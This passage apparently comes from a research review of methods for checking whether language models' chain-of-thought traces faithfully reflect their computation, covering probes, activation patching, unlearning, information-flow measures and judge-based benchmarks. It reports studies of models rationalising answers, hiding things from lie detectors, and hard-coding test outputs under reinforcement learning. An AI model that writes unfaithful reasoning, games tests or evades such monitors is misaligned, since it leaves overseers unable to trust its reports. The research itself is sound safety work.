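Instructed rationalisation is meant to control how the model reasons as well as what the text contains. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* describes an experiment on seven open models with maths problems from AQuA and GSM8K. For the genuine traces, each model solved the problems step by step, and Angdembay and colleagues kept the traces that ended in the correct answer. For the rationalised traces, they told the same model the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing" reasoning that led to it. The traces in both groups therefore end in correct answers.

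They then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, could tell the groups apart. They removed the instruction, gave the model the question and the finished trace, and recorded its states at the last token in every layer. The table compares the probe's AUROC on held-out problems with that of a classifier using only surface features of the text.

| Model | Traces | Probe | Surface features |
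|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 248 | 0.786 | 0.665 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 277 | 0.772 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 229 | 0.757 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3 8B | 175 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 243 | 0.702 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 251 | 0.675 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 distilled, 8B | 81 | 0.627 | 0.473 |

Trying every layer and reporting the best one would produce some good scores by luck. To allow for this, Angdembay and colleagues shuffled the labels B times and repeated the search for the best layer after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, then

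p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Five of the seven models reached it, and the other two had values of 0.020 and 0.025.

The probes clearly detect something, but it may not be rationalisation. The text a given model reads determines its internal states, so once the researchers removed the instruction, any difference between the two groups had to come from the questions and traces themselves. The probes may pick up subtler patterns than a count of words or symbols would, but they have no access to the states the model was in when it wrote the trace. For example, they may detect that the model processes an instructed trace as slightly unnatural text when the instruction that prompted it is missing.

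The labels are also uncertain. The two groups have problems in common, so the model could often have solved a problem without being given the answer. When told that the answer is 42 and asked for the reasoning, it may do the arithmetic anyway. The instruction gives the model the answer in advance, but doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the calculation it writes down. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of prompt to create training examples of post-hoc reasoning, so their labels are uncertain too.

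### From constructed to annotated cases

If instructed rationalisations resemble natural ones, a probe trained on them should also work on traces that nobody instructed. Angdembay and colleagues tested this on the FaithCoT-Bench traces from Llama and Qwen, using the experts' labels. They did the same with probes trained on their hint-induced flips, in which a model had switched to the correct answer after a hint without mentioning it. To avoid choosing a lucky layer, they averaged the AUROC over all the layers:

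| Probe trained on | Llama, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Qwen, wrong answers | Qwen, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalisations | 0.431 | 0.557 | – | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced flips from maths problems | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.484 | 0.425 |

The instructed probes did not generalize to either group of annotated traces. Only the hint probe's score of 0.616 on Llama's wrong answers was significantly above chance (p = 0.017). The researchers had chosen this test and its Qwen equivalent in advance as their two primary tests. Correcting for both raises the p-value to 0.034.

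The hint probe's score of 0.616 is low, but a probe trained directly on the annotated wrong answers reached only 0.67 in Llama. The hint probe did nearly as well without seeing the annotators' labels.

Difficulty could explain this result, because the hint traces come from harder problems than the genuine ones, and annotators may find more unfaithfulness in hard problems. To check, the researchers tested the classifier that had partly separated the two groups using only the questions on the annotated wrong answers. It scored only 0.413. In another control, they trained a classifier on the output of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, given the same traces. It scored 0.476, which is no better than guessing.

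These controls make the simplest explanations less likely. But a trace can show that a model is struggling even when the question doesn't look hard, and a stronger text model than RoBERTa might have found the same signal as the probe. Angdembay and colleagues say they don't know what the hint traces and the annotated traces have in common. The hint probe also worked only on wrong answers, which is odd because all the traces it was trained on end in correct ones. The small sample may explain this, since only 26 of Llama's correct answers were labeled unfaithful.

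The results for Qwen make the finding look less general. With hints on maths problems, the probe showed no sign of transfer in Qwen. With hints on LogiQA's logic questions, the pattern reversed, and the probe transferred in Qwen (0.553, p = 0.046) but not in Llama. This exploratory result came from one of three comparisons and would not survive a correction for all three. A lack of training data is unlikely to explain the failure in Llama, because the LogiQA set had 231 hint traces and the maths set only 185.

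The failure in Qwen on maths hints also does not show that the two kinds of unfaithfulness differ. Even a probe trained directly on Qwen's 126 annotated wrong answers reached only 0.55, so there was little signal to detect.

Many of the flips may also have been due to chance. When the researchers kept only the 47 Llama problems that the model had failed repeatedly, the average transfer score was 0.596, close to the original 0.616. They take this as a sign that mislabelled flips do not explain the result. With so few traces, though, the score was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078).

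A deeper problem with using the annotations as the target is that the experts looked for visible signs of rationalisation, such as skipped steps and unexplained reversals. An instructed trace, which the model wrote to be clear and convincing, should have few of these signs. A probe that detected rationalisation could therefore fail this test because the annotators had missed the well-written cases. The failure shows that the two references disagree, but not which one is closer to the truth.

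### Changes of model, subject and language

A detector may also fail when the model, subject or language changes. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied these changes, though not the change from constructed to annotated cases. The researchers produced ten versions of each of 750 questions, including paraphrases, translations and prompts with a planted cue, and collected 14,996 traces from two models. They based the labels on how they had constructed each case and on expert checks.

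Their own detector, SIFT, follows how a model's internal states change between layers and between steps. Its training discourages it from using features that work only for some versions of the data, and it can decline to judge a trace. These are the AUROCs before and after each kind of change:

| Detector | Original setting | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint mentions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
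| Response to edited traces | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Classifier on mixed features | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The detector that scored highest in the original setting had the largest drop on new subjects. SIFT's drops were small partly because it had the lowest score in the original setting, and it clearly outperformed the others only in a new language. It also left 51% of traces unclassified, and these were longer on average and more often had wrong answers. When SIFT and the mixed-feature classifier each classified 70% of the traces, their overall scores were not significantly different.

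Some of the paper's other claims don't match its data. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that random variation between training runs causes over 80% of detectors' instability. Their figures support this only for the attention detector. For the other five, the share is about 30% or less. Their overall score for a detector is

κ × 2(1 − v)s / ((1 − v) + s),

where κ is the share of traces it judges, v is how often an irrelevant change flips its verdict, and s is how often it responds correctly to a relevant change. SIFT's reported values of 0.49, 0.10 and 0.76 give 0.40, not the reported 0.72. The same formula gives the mixed-feature classifier 0.73. Elsewhere, the paper puts SIFT's s at 0.26. It also reports SIFT results for GPT-4o and Claude 3, although SIFT needs internal states that outsiders can't get from those models.

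Mohammad and colleagues' assumption that changing the model family leaves the faithfulness label unchanged is also doubtful. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, the same sentence about Berlin was faithful for one edited copy of a model and unfaithful for another, so a detector whose verdict changes with the model may be correct. SIFT's guarantee about its error rate also assumes that the traces used to calibrate it come from the same distribution as those it judges, and a change of setting can violate that assumption.

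The paper also includes a simple theorem that holds regardless of the data. If a faithful and an unfaithful mechanism respond identically to every intervention a detector can make, and the detector's score depends only on those responses, then both mechanisms must get the same score. A larger detector or more data from the same interventions wouldn't help tell them apart.

### Why an easy construction can mislead

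When researchers give every unfaithful example the same cause, a classifier can score well by learning the features that cause produces. Natural rationalisations may come from a guess, a remembered answer or a tendency to agree with the user, and may not have any of those features. A more controlled set of examples can therefore raise a detector's score while making it a poorer measure of how well the detector identifies natural rationalisations.

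The probe results fit this explanation. Probes trained on instructed traces worked moderately well on hint-induced traces, and vice versa, with average AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.63. For both kinds of trace, the researchers had put the correct answer in the prompt and then removed it before probing. The main difference between genuine and constructed traces pointed in a similar direction in the two sets, while the corresponding direction for Llama's annotated wrong answers was, if anything, slightly opposite. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that whatever signal carried over from the hints was weaker than the one the two constructions shared.

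Comparing cases within a single construction removes some of these marks. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked only at hinted prompts where the model had chosen the hinted option. Their probes had to separate cases where the hint influenced the answer from cases where the model would have chosen the same option anyway. The probes did better than a monitor that read the text, though by a smaller margin in Llama. The mere presence of a hint is less likely to explain success on this task, but the task covers only one cause of unfaithfulness.

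Lie detection research has the same problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At the threshold the researchers used, it caught only 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction, and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. They caution that the missed lies were subtle, so the detector may not be broken. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that could distinguish between instructions even when the responses contained no true or false claims. A probe that scores well on instructed lies may therefore be detecting only the instruction.

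Training a model to lie removes the need to instruct it to, but makes the labels harder to check. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to make a false statement may believe it or may repeat it by reflex. They trained 13 models to hide something that their reasoning traces acknowledged. Three detectors based on internal states or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models (chance is 0.5).

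A judge that read the reasoning traces scored 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had used the same traces to confirm that the models were lying, which favoured the judge. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field still lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

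## Interventions on the model's internal states

When two different computations produce the same text, researchers might still be able to tell them apart by examining the model's internal states. With an open model, they can change those states, or the model's weights, and see whether the answer changes. If such experiments reliably showed which traces reflect the computation, they could provide the reference labels that hints, annotators and instructed traces have not provided.

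### Copying a step from one run into another

Activation patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another run to test what those states cause. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) applied it to lookup puzzles about made-up words. For example, the model might be told that the keeper of Blick is Grunkum and the rival of Grunkum is Tavo, then asked for the rival of the keeper of Blick. It writes "Grunkum" as its first step and answers "Tavo".

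The researchers also write a version in which one fact is different. Suppose the keeper of Blick is now Melf, and both prompts include the fact that the rival of Melf is Dorin. The answer to the altered puzzle is then Dorin. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the altered puzzle and store its activations at one layer, at the tokens where it writes "Melf".
2. Run it on the original puzzle, and put the stored activations in place of its own at the tokens where it has written "Grunkum".
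3. Let it finish, and record the answer.

The trace still reads "Grunkum". If the answer changes to Dorin, the researchers count it as causally dependent on the step. If it changes to anything else, they count the result only as a disruption. Like the counterfactual answers in the arithmetic tasks, this flip-to-target rule distinguishes a model that used the step's content from one whose computation the patch merely damaged.

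They compared patching with an ordinary text edit, in which they replaced "Grunkum" with "Melf" in the trace itself and let the model continue. The puzzles had two to six steps:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Flips to target, patching | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Flips to target, text editing | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Gap on matched items | 11.4 points | 9.9 points |
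| Patching, two-step puzzles | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Patching, six-step puzzles | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

About three quarters of the larger model's steps passed. When the researchers patched the same activations into a random position instead, only 11.3% of answers flipped to the target, and patching after the model had answered never changed anything. The effect appeared only in the early and middle layers and was gone by layer 20 of 36.

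Text editing gave the higher score for both models and at every puzzle length. In the larger model, 111 steps passed only under text editing and 14 only under patching. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two-step puzzles compared with 6.6 points for six-step puzzles. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness and that its scores are best treated as upper bounds.

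However, the gap may only show that patching is the weaker intervention. A text edit changes what the model computes at those tokens in every layer. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in place in the layers below, where later tokens can still read it. When the two names differed in length, the patch also covered only part of the name. Even patching the original fact in the prompt, which the researchers treat as the upper limit of what patching can achieve, flipped only 83% of answers, fewer than the text edits did. (They report that patching a step achieves about 96% of this limit, but 76.9 out of 83 is 93%.)

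Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also object that a model may respond to a text edit just by rereading its altered transcript. But rereading is how a model uses its trace, since later tokens attend to earlier ones. The patch also interferes with this attention.

Passing the patching test is good evidence that the model used the name written in that step. But a label based on this test can't independently validate a metric like adding mistakes, because that metric also changes a step and measures the effect on the answer. Patching also requires knowing which state to copy and which answer should follow. That is easy when each step is a single name from a list, but nobody knows how to do it for a step in a legal argument. The results come from two small models of one family, on one kind of puzzle, and only from runs with a correct answer in exactly the right format.

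### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that reads a property from a model's internal states shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. For example, a model given the user's opinion will probably represent it somewhere, so a probe could find the opinion even if it had no effect on the answer. To learn whether it has an effect, researchers have to remove the opinion from the internal states and see whether the answer changes.

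Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured both things on the same questions. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Five open models answered each question directly and again after writing a trace, and the researchers listed the features that were active at the answer position each time. They then removed the features on both lists from the direct run:

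Δp = p(answer | original state) − p(answer | state without the shared features).

A large Δp means that the answer depended on concepts that were also active after the trace.

Overlap between the two lists barely predicted Δp. Questions with above-median overlap had above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model can therefore have many of the same concepts active in both runs even when those concepts have little effect on its answer.

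The researchers tested whether removing other features would have the same effect. For Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, the average Δp was 0.64 for the shared features and 0.14 to 0.17 for three kinds of randomly chosen features. But removing an equal number of the most strongly active features, shared or not, gave 0.68. The shared features may therefore matter because they are strongly active, and their reappearance after the trace may add nothing.

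Some of the features were also generic, meaning they were shared on more than 90% of questions. When the researchers left these out, the effect was unchanged in the Qwen models, but only 30% of it remained in Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA. They also tested whether the features merely encoded the answer's letter, but removing the features for isolated letters made almost no difference. Some features could still encode the answer's content, which both runs would share because they reach the same answer.

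Even a convincing Δp is weak evidence that the trace describes the model's computation accurately, because the measure uses the state at the answer position and never compares it with the written steps. Suppose a model computes 36 + 59 with its lookup table, both when it answers directly and when it answers after a trace that describes column addition. The features for 95 would be active in both runs, removing them would lower the probability of 95, and the trace would get a high score even though it describes the wrong method. Wang and colleagues present Δp as a measure of whether the two runs reuse the same causally important features, and they don't claim that it settles whether a trace is faithful.

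The choice of layer is another difficulty. On LogiQA, Llama 3.1 8B had a higher peak Δp than Gemma 2 2B (0.350 against 0.269) but a lower average over all layers (0.145 against 0.197). The researchers recommend reporting either the peak or the average, but the two measures rank these models' faithfulness in opposite orders.

The paper had no ground truth to test against, so it compared Δp with existing metrics on Llama's LogiQA traces. The correlations were about 0.10 with the text-based metrics, 0.25 with a metric based on unlearning and 0.30 with a score based on internal circuits. The paper argues that low correlations are expected because each metric captures something different, but they would also be low if some of the metrics captured very little. A higher circuit score means a less faithful trace, so the positive correlation with that score means that the two measures tend to disagree.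 The paper does not explain this disagreement.

### Making the model forget a step

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step, because a model can often work out a deleted step again from what it knows. Zaman and Srivastava applied this method, FUR, to traces that failed the hint test.

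It trains a separate copy of the model to forget each sentence of a trace. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the loss for a step y after a prompt x as

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the copy and β is a constant. The loss falls as the copy gives the step a lower probability than the original did. A second term penalises changes to the copy's predictions on other reasoning steps. Only content words count, because the copies otherwise tended to lose the ability to write reasoning at all.

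A trace passes if at least one of the copies, answering without a trace, no longer gives the original answer. A graded version scores each step by how much the probability of the original answer falls.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Training reduced the probability of the targeted step by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and the questions. The copies gave the same answers as before to 95% to 99.5% of a sample of other questions, and their general knowledge scores barely changed. FUR classified between 22% and 71% of traces as faithful, a higher share than the test that adds mistakes in 12 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that text-based tests may underestimate faithfulness.

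Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used patching and reached the opposite conclusion. The two results don't strictly conflict, since they come from different tasks and models and concern different questions. Patching tests whether a model uses what it has written, while FUR tests whether the model also relies on the knowledge in a trace when it writes nothing. But the two methods give different answers about whether text edits give scores that are too high or too low.

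The side effects of unlearning are a bigger problem. Llama 3.2 3B kept 96.1% of its answers to other OpenbookQA questions after unlearning one step. But FUR passes a trace if unlearning any one step changes the answer, and the traces had about five steps each. If each round of unlearning changed the answer by accident 3.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of traces would pass by accident (1 − 0.961⁵). The accidental rate is probably higher on the question that the unlearned step was about.

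Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether unlearning itself affects the scores by making models forget either irrelevant knowledge or a reasoning step with its words shuffled. Both controls still produced substantial faithfulness scores. They also helped explain why FUR's scores vary so much with model size and trace length. Length is a likely factor because a longer trace gives the model more chances to change its answer.

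This undermines one of FUR's main advantages. Tutek and colleagues describe the score as a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model may have another route to the answer or may not have fully forgotten the step. The bound holds only if answers change for the intended reason. Suppose that forgetting the real steps changes the answer for 60 of 100 traces, and forgetting shuffled steps changes it for 40. Then 60 is no longer a minimum for the number of faithful traces, and nobody can tell which of the 60 are faithful. The same doubt applies to the finding in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that FUR classified most of one model's traces as faithful although they did not mention the hint.

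Two other findings that Tutek and colleagues offer in support are open to the same explanation. Stronger forgetting was correlated with more changed answers (0.935), but stronger training also does more incidental damage. After forgetting, 67% to 94% of the models' new traces supported a different answer, but the researchers had looked only at cases where the answer given after the trace had also changed, so most of those traces would be expected to support a different answer.

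FUR and Δp also both apply only to questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Otherwise, researchers could not assume that it reasons in the same way both times. But this excludes every question on which writing the trace changed the answer, which is where the trace is most likely to have contributed to the answer.

### Measuring the flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) avoids that restriction by measuring how much the answer depends on the prompt and how much on the trace. It requires a faithful trace to contain enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency), to account for everything relevant in the prompt (completeness), and to be necessary for the model to reach the answer (necessity). Completeness restates the causal condition from *CASE*.

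For sufficiency, they give the trace to a separate model and measure how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two, they block the model's attention when it writes the answer. Blocking the prompt leaves p(A | C), and blocking the trace leaves p(A | P). They then compare each with the normal distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

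KL-DE = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)).

A faithful trace should have a low KL-DE and a high KL-Nec. A second pair of measures, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec, estimates how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token and gives the prompt's and the trace's shares of the total sensitivity.

Despite its name, p(A | C) can depend on more than the text of the trace. The mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt, but the trace's tokens did attend to it, so their internal states can still carry information from it. A hint in the prompt could influence the answer through those states without appearing in the text, and KL-DE would not count this as a shortcut.

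To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues used questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four LLM judges classified whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By their classifications, 89.4% of traces from Qwen3-8B did, compared with 54.3% from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful. The uncertainty and gradient measures did, but KL-Nec rated the distilled model as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

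This check can expose a bad measure, and it gave good reason to distrust KL-Nec, but it can't do much to confirm a good one. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ordering them correctly. The successes also aren't independent, because Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of the same total, and when one rises the other tends to fall. The statistical significance comes from the number of questions. It shows that the models differ on the measure, but faithfulness may not be the reason, since they also differ in size and training, and perhaps in how much they write.

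Length alone could produce the right order for the gradient measures. If every token had equal influence, a trace following a 200-token prompt would have 80% of the total influence at 800 tokens and 90% at 1,800. A more informative test would compare traces from a single model to see whether those that acknowledge the hint score better than those that don't. This would give an AUROC instead of one correct ordering.

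The paper's training experiments provide somewhat better evidence. In one, models trained to repair faulty code learned to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with four variants designed to make the model rely on its trace. Three variants made models much more likely to show the hard-coding in their traces and also lowered Grad-DE. The fourth variant and ordinary training did neither. The expected pattern therefore held across five conditions instead of two, and it also held for a larger model. But the variants alter attention, gradients or the prompt's representation during training, which is close to what the measures record.

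Jia and colleagues treat the gradient measures as primary, partly because KL-DE becomes erratic when a model assigns its answer a probability near 1. They describe all the measures as diagnostics rather than definitive tests. They also discuss using a substitute model when the original is closed, but warn that the necessity score then measures whether the substitute needs the trace, not whether the original does. If the substitute can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the score will be low even if the original model relied on its trace throughout.

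### Whose computation a detector reads

The same warning applies to VERITAS, a detector that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. VERITAS translates a model's internal states into words. For each layer, it estimates how a state there would affect the model's later output, and finds the vocabulary items that this effect favours. The researchers took questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, and looked for words whose internal directions matched the average difference between the two kinds of trace. A classifier then predicts whether a new trace is faithful from how strongly its states align with those words at each layer and over the course of the trace.

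VERITAS was tested on FaithCoT-Bench, with the annotators' verdicts as the labels. It feeds each question and finished trace to a replay model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-4B, and examines that model's internal states as it processes the text. It doesn't examine the states that the benchmark's four models were in when they wrote the traces.

VERITAS had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces) of 0.72 with Qwen3-4B, which wrote none of the traces, and 0.70 with Llama, which wrote some of them. It therefore can't have needed access to the computation that produced the trace. When a model processes an argument, its internal states will reflect gaps and abrupt conclusions that an annotator would also notice, and the classifier may have learned to detect this.

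Two further findings fit this reading. The words associated with faithful traces related to the question's context and to checking, while those associated with unfaithful traces related to explaining and reporting an answer, a difference that a reader could plausibly notice in the text. The researchers also report that a classifier trained on Llama's states retained 81% to 89% of its normal balanced accuracy when applied unchanged to Qwen3-4B's states, although this was only about 0.56 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5.

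VERITAS beat simpler probes and the LLM judges, but the judges were small models that had not been trained on the labels. None of the baselines was a classifier trained on the text with the same labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether internal states add anything beyond the text. Scoring Llama's own traces separately would be another useful test. If the detector picks up the computation that produced a trace, it should work better when those traces are replayed through Llama than through Qwen3-4B.

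*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* describes a detector that correctly examines the same model that wrote the traces, Llama 3.1 8B. For each sentence, the detector selects a few informative tokens and identifies which internal features contributed to them, using a simplified replacement for parts of the network. This produces a graph of the features and their influence on one another. The detector condenses these graphs into an "internal" account of the reasoning, builds an "external" account from the displayed sentences, and scores the trace by the distance between the two.

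A large distance sounds like direct evidence that the text and the computation disagree. But the external account also consists of the model's hidden states, averaged over each sentence, so the detector compares two summaries of the same network's activity. It also learns the distance from the annotators' labels. With y = 1 for a trace labelled unfaithful, s for the distance and m for a fixed margin, training minimises

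(1 − y)s + y × max(0, m − s).

This reduces the distance between the two accounts when the annotators called a trace faithful and increases it when they did not. A large distance therefore means the trace resembles those the annotators marked as unfaithful. If a well-written rationalisation misled them, the detector learns to give it a small distance.

The detector's accuracy ranged from 69% to 78% across the four subjects. It was lowest on logic questions, where the detector's F1 score was 60.8, compared with 59.4 for an LLM judge that saw only the text. The annotators called 68% of the benchmark's logic traces faithful, so approving every trace would be about as accurate, although the share may differ among Llama's own traces.

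Using the model that wrote the chain still matters because it makes a decisive test possible. The stepwise and skip-step transformers can write identical arithmetic chains. A detector that replays both chains through a third model must give them the same score, since the input is the same. A detector that examines the internal states of the model that wrote each chain could in principle tell them apart, and researchers could check its results against how each model responds to a changed step.

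## The model's own outputs as the reference

Most faithfulness tests compare a model's outputs with one another rather than examining its internal states, which developers of commercial models rarely let outsiders access. A researcher changes the prompt or the trace, collects another answer, and judges the faithfulness of the original trace by comparing the outputs.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they don't examine how the model produced the answer or the explanation. Training could make the two agree even if the parts of the network that produce them share no parameters.

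For example, suppose a model has to say whether 4,563 is divisible by 9. It divides, finds no remainder and answers yes, but it explains its answer by saying that the digits add up to 18, a multiple of 9. If a researcher changes the number to 4,564, the digits add up to 19, so the explanation implies that the model should answer no, and it does. The two methods agree for every whole number, so the model's answers always match its explanation, even though the explanation is unfaithful.

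A model can also be inconsistent but faithful. Suppose it is choosing between two job applicants. On one run it gives more weight to experience, reports this, and picks the first applicant. On another run, chance variation leads it to give more weight to qualifications, which it also reports, and it picks the second. The outputs contradict each other, but both traces are accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, but that holds only if the model reasons the same way each time. Chance variation also affected their own measurements when they repeated the tests three times on seven models. The results of the existing tests varied widely because the models wrote different explanations on each run.

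Researchers still use self-consistency to label explanations as faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses two measures. In the first, researchers edit an explanation until it supports a different answer, then show it to the model in a new session. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that always followed the explanation it was shown would pass every time. The second measure labels the top quarter of scores in each dataset as faithful, so about a quarter of the explanations pass regardless of how the model reasoned.

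### The answer without a trace

One way to compare outputs with little compute is to ask each question twice, once with a trace and once without. If the answer is the same, the trace counts as unfaithful, because the model apparently did not need it. Lanham and colleagues used this measure to compare models of different sizes, after finding that it closely predicted the results of early answering and adding mistakes. Their model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than both the smaller and larger models.

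Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found similar trends in some of them. They also noticed that weak models often favour one letter. A model that always answers A will give the same answer with and without a trace, whatever the trace contains. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model, answering without a trace, chose the same letter as before:

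normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that match with and without a trace) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling).

With this correction, the weak models no longer stood out as unfaithful, but the score now closely tracked accuracy. In a linear fit, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% for the original. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a measure so close to accuracy captures faithfulness, and caution against using it.

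Much of this correlation may come from the formula itself. Here are three invented models answering questions with four options:

| Model | Accuracy | Answers that match | Letters that stay the same | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always knows the answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The third model's answer letters usually change because shuffling the options moves the correct one. More generally, if a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, with or without a trace, its normalised score is exactly four times its accuracy, whatever the trace contains.

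A model's accuracy also limits its possible scores on the original measure. If a model is right on a share p₀ of questions without a trace and p₁ with one, it must be right both times, and so give matching answers, on at least p₀ + p₁ − 1 of them. On ARC Easy, where Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time either way, at least 92% of its traces would count as unfaithful regardless of their content.

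The measure is a particularly poor reference for early answering because early answering also starts by asking the model for an answer with none of the trace. Comparing the two would partly compare early answering with itself.

### The stance before and after planted reasoning

RFEval, the benchmark in which Han and colleagues plant flawed reasoning, uses the tested model's stated position, or stance, as its reference. The tested model responds to each of the 7,186 items with and without the planted reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 identifies which answer each part of each output supports. The tested model passes if both outputs are coherent and its stance changes.

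About half of the cases passed, and in most of the failures the output after the planted argument was incoherent. Han and colleagues call their definition a "behavioral proxy" because they can evaluate it from the text alone. Using it as a reference for other text-based metrics is therefore circular. A pass means that the reasoning and the answer fit together and that changing the reasoning has an effect. Consistency checks and tests that add mistakes already measure roughly the same things.

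The model that checks divisibility by dividing could pass this test. Its normal output is coherent. If the planted argument wrongly gives 19 as the sum of the digits of 4,563, the model might rely on this and answer no, which would also be coherent. But its original explanation would still describe a method it hadn't used.

RFEval also leaves out items where the planted argument supports the stance the model had already reached. In a true-or-false task, the planted argument always supports the wrong answer, so the model had answered almost all the remaining items correctly. This is close to the filter that Pan and Pan analysed, which can make a model look more faithful than it is. When the task was to judge whether a scientific paper was acceptable, only 47% of items remained on average.

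One of the benchmark's main findings is that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that developers reward correct answers and the right format without rewarding coherent reasoning. But rewarding correct answers may also teach a model to recover from errors, including planted ones. A model that recovers without acknowledging the error fails the test, so the lower pass rates may partly reflect this skill.

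### A judge from the same family

o3 also wrote RFEval's planted arguments, and two of the twelve models in the main comparison were OpenAI's own gpt-oss models. There is little sign that o3 favoured them, since they had two of the three lowest scores. Human annotators also agreed with most of o3's readings.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges tended to score other models in their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable preference in any of three families. Such preferences are hard to measure because a family's answers may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* accounted for this by subtracting human ratings of the same answers.

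That correction can't be applied to faithfulness, because there are no trusted ratings to subtract. Shared mistakes may also be a bigger risk than favouritism, since a judge trained similarly to the model may find a rationalisation convincing for the same reasons the model wrote it. In the extreme case, where a model judges its own traces, the label shows only that the model agrees with itself.

Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk, but the judge still has access only to the text. Young found that classifiers can disagree widely even about whether a trace acknowledges a hint.

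### Agreement with earlier metrics

Researchers without labels sometimes compare a new metric with older ones, as Wang and colleagues did with Δp. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* presents another way to compare metrics, FaithMATE, which trains a model to do well on one metric and checks whether its scores on others also improve.

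For each question, the researchers sampled several traces and scored them with the chosen metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. The text-based metrics were early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens. The unlearning metric was a graded version of FUR.

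| Metric used for training | Metric measured afterwards | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based | Another text-based metric, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| Text-based | Another text-based metric, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
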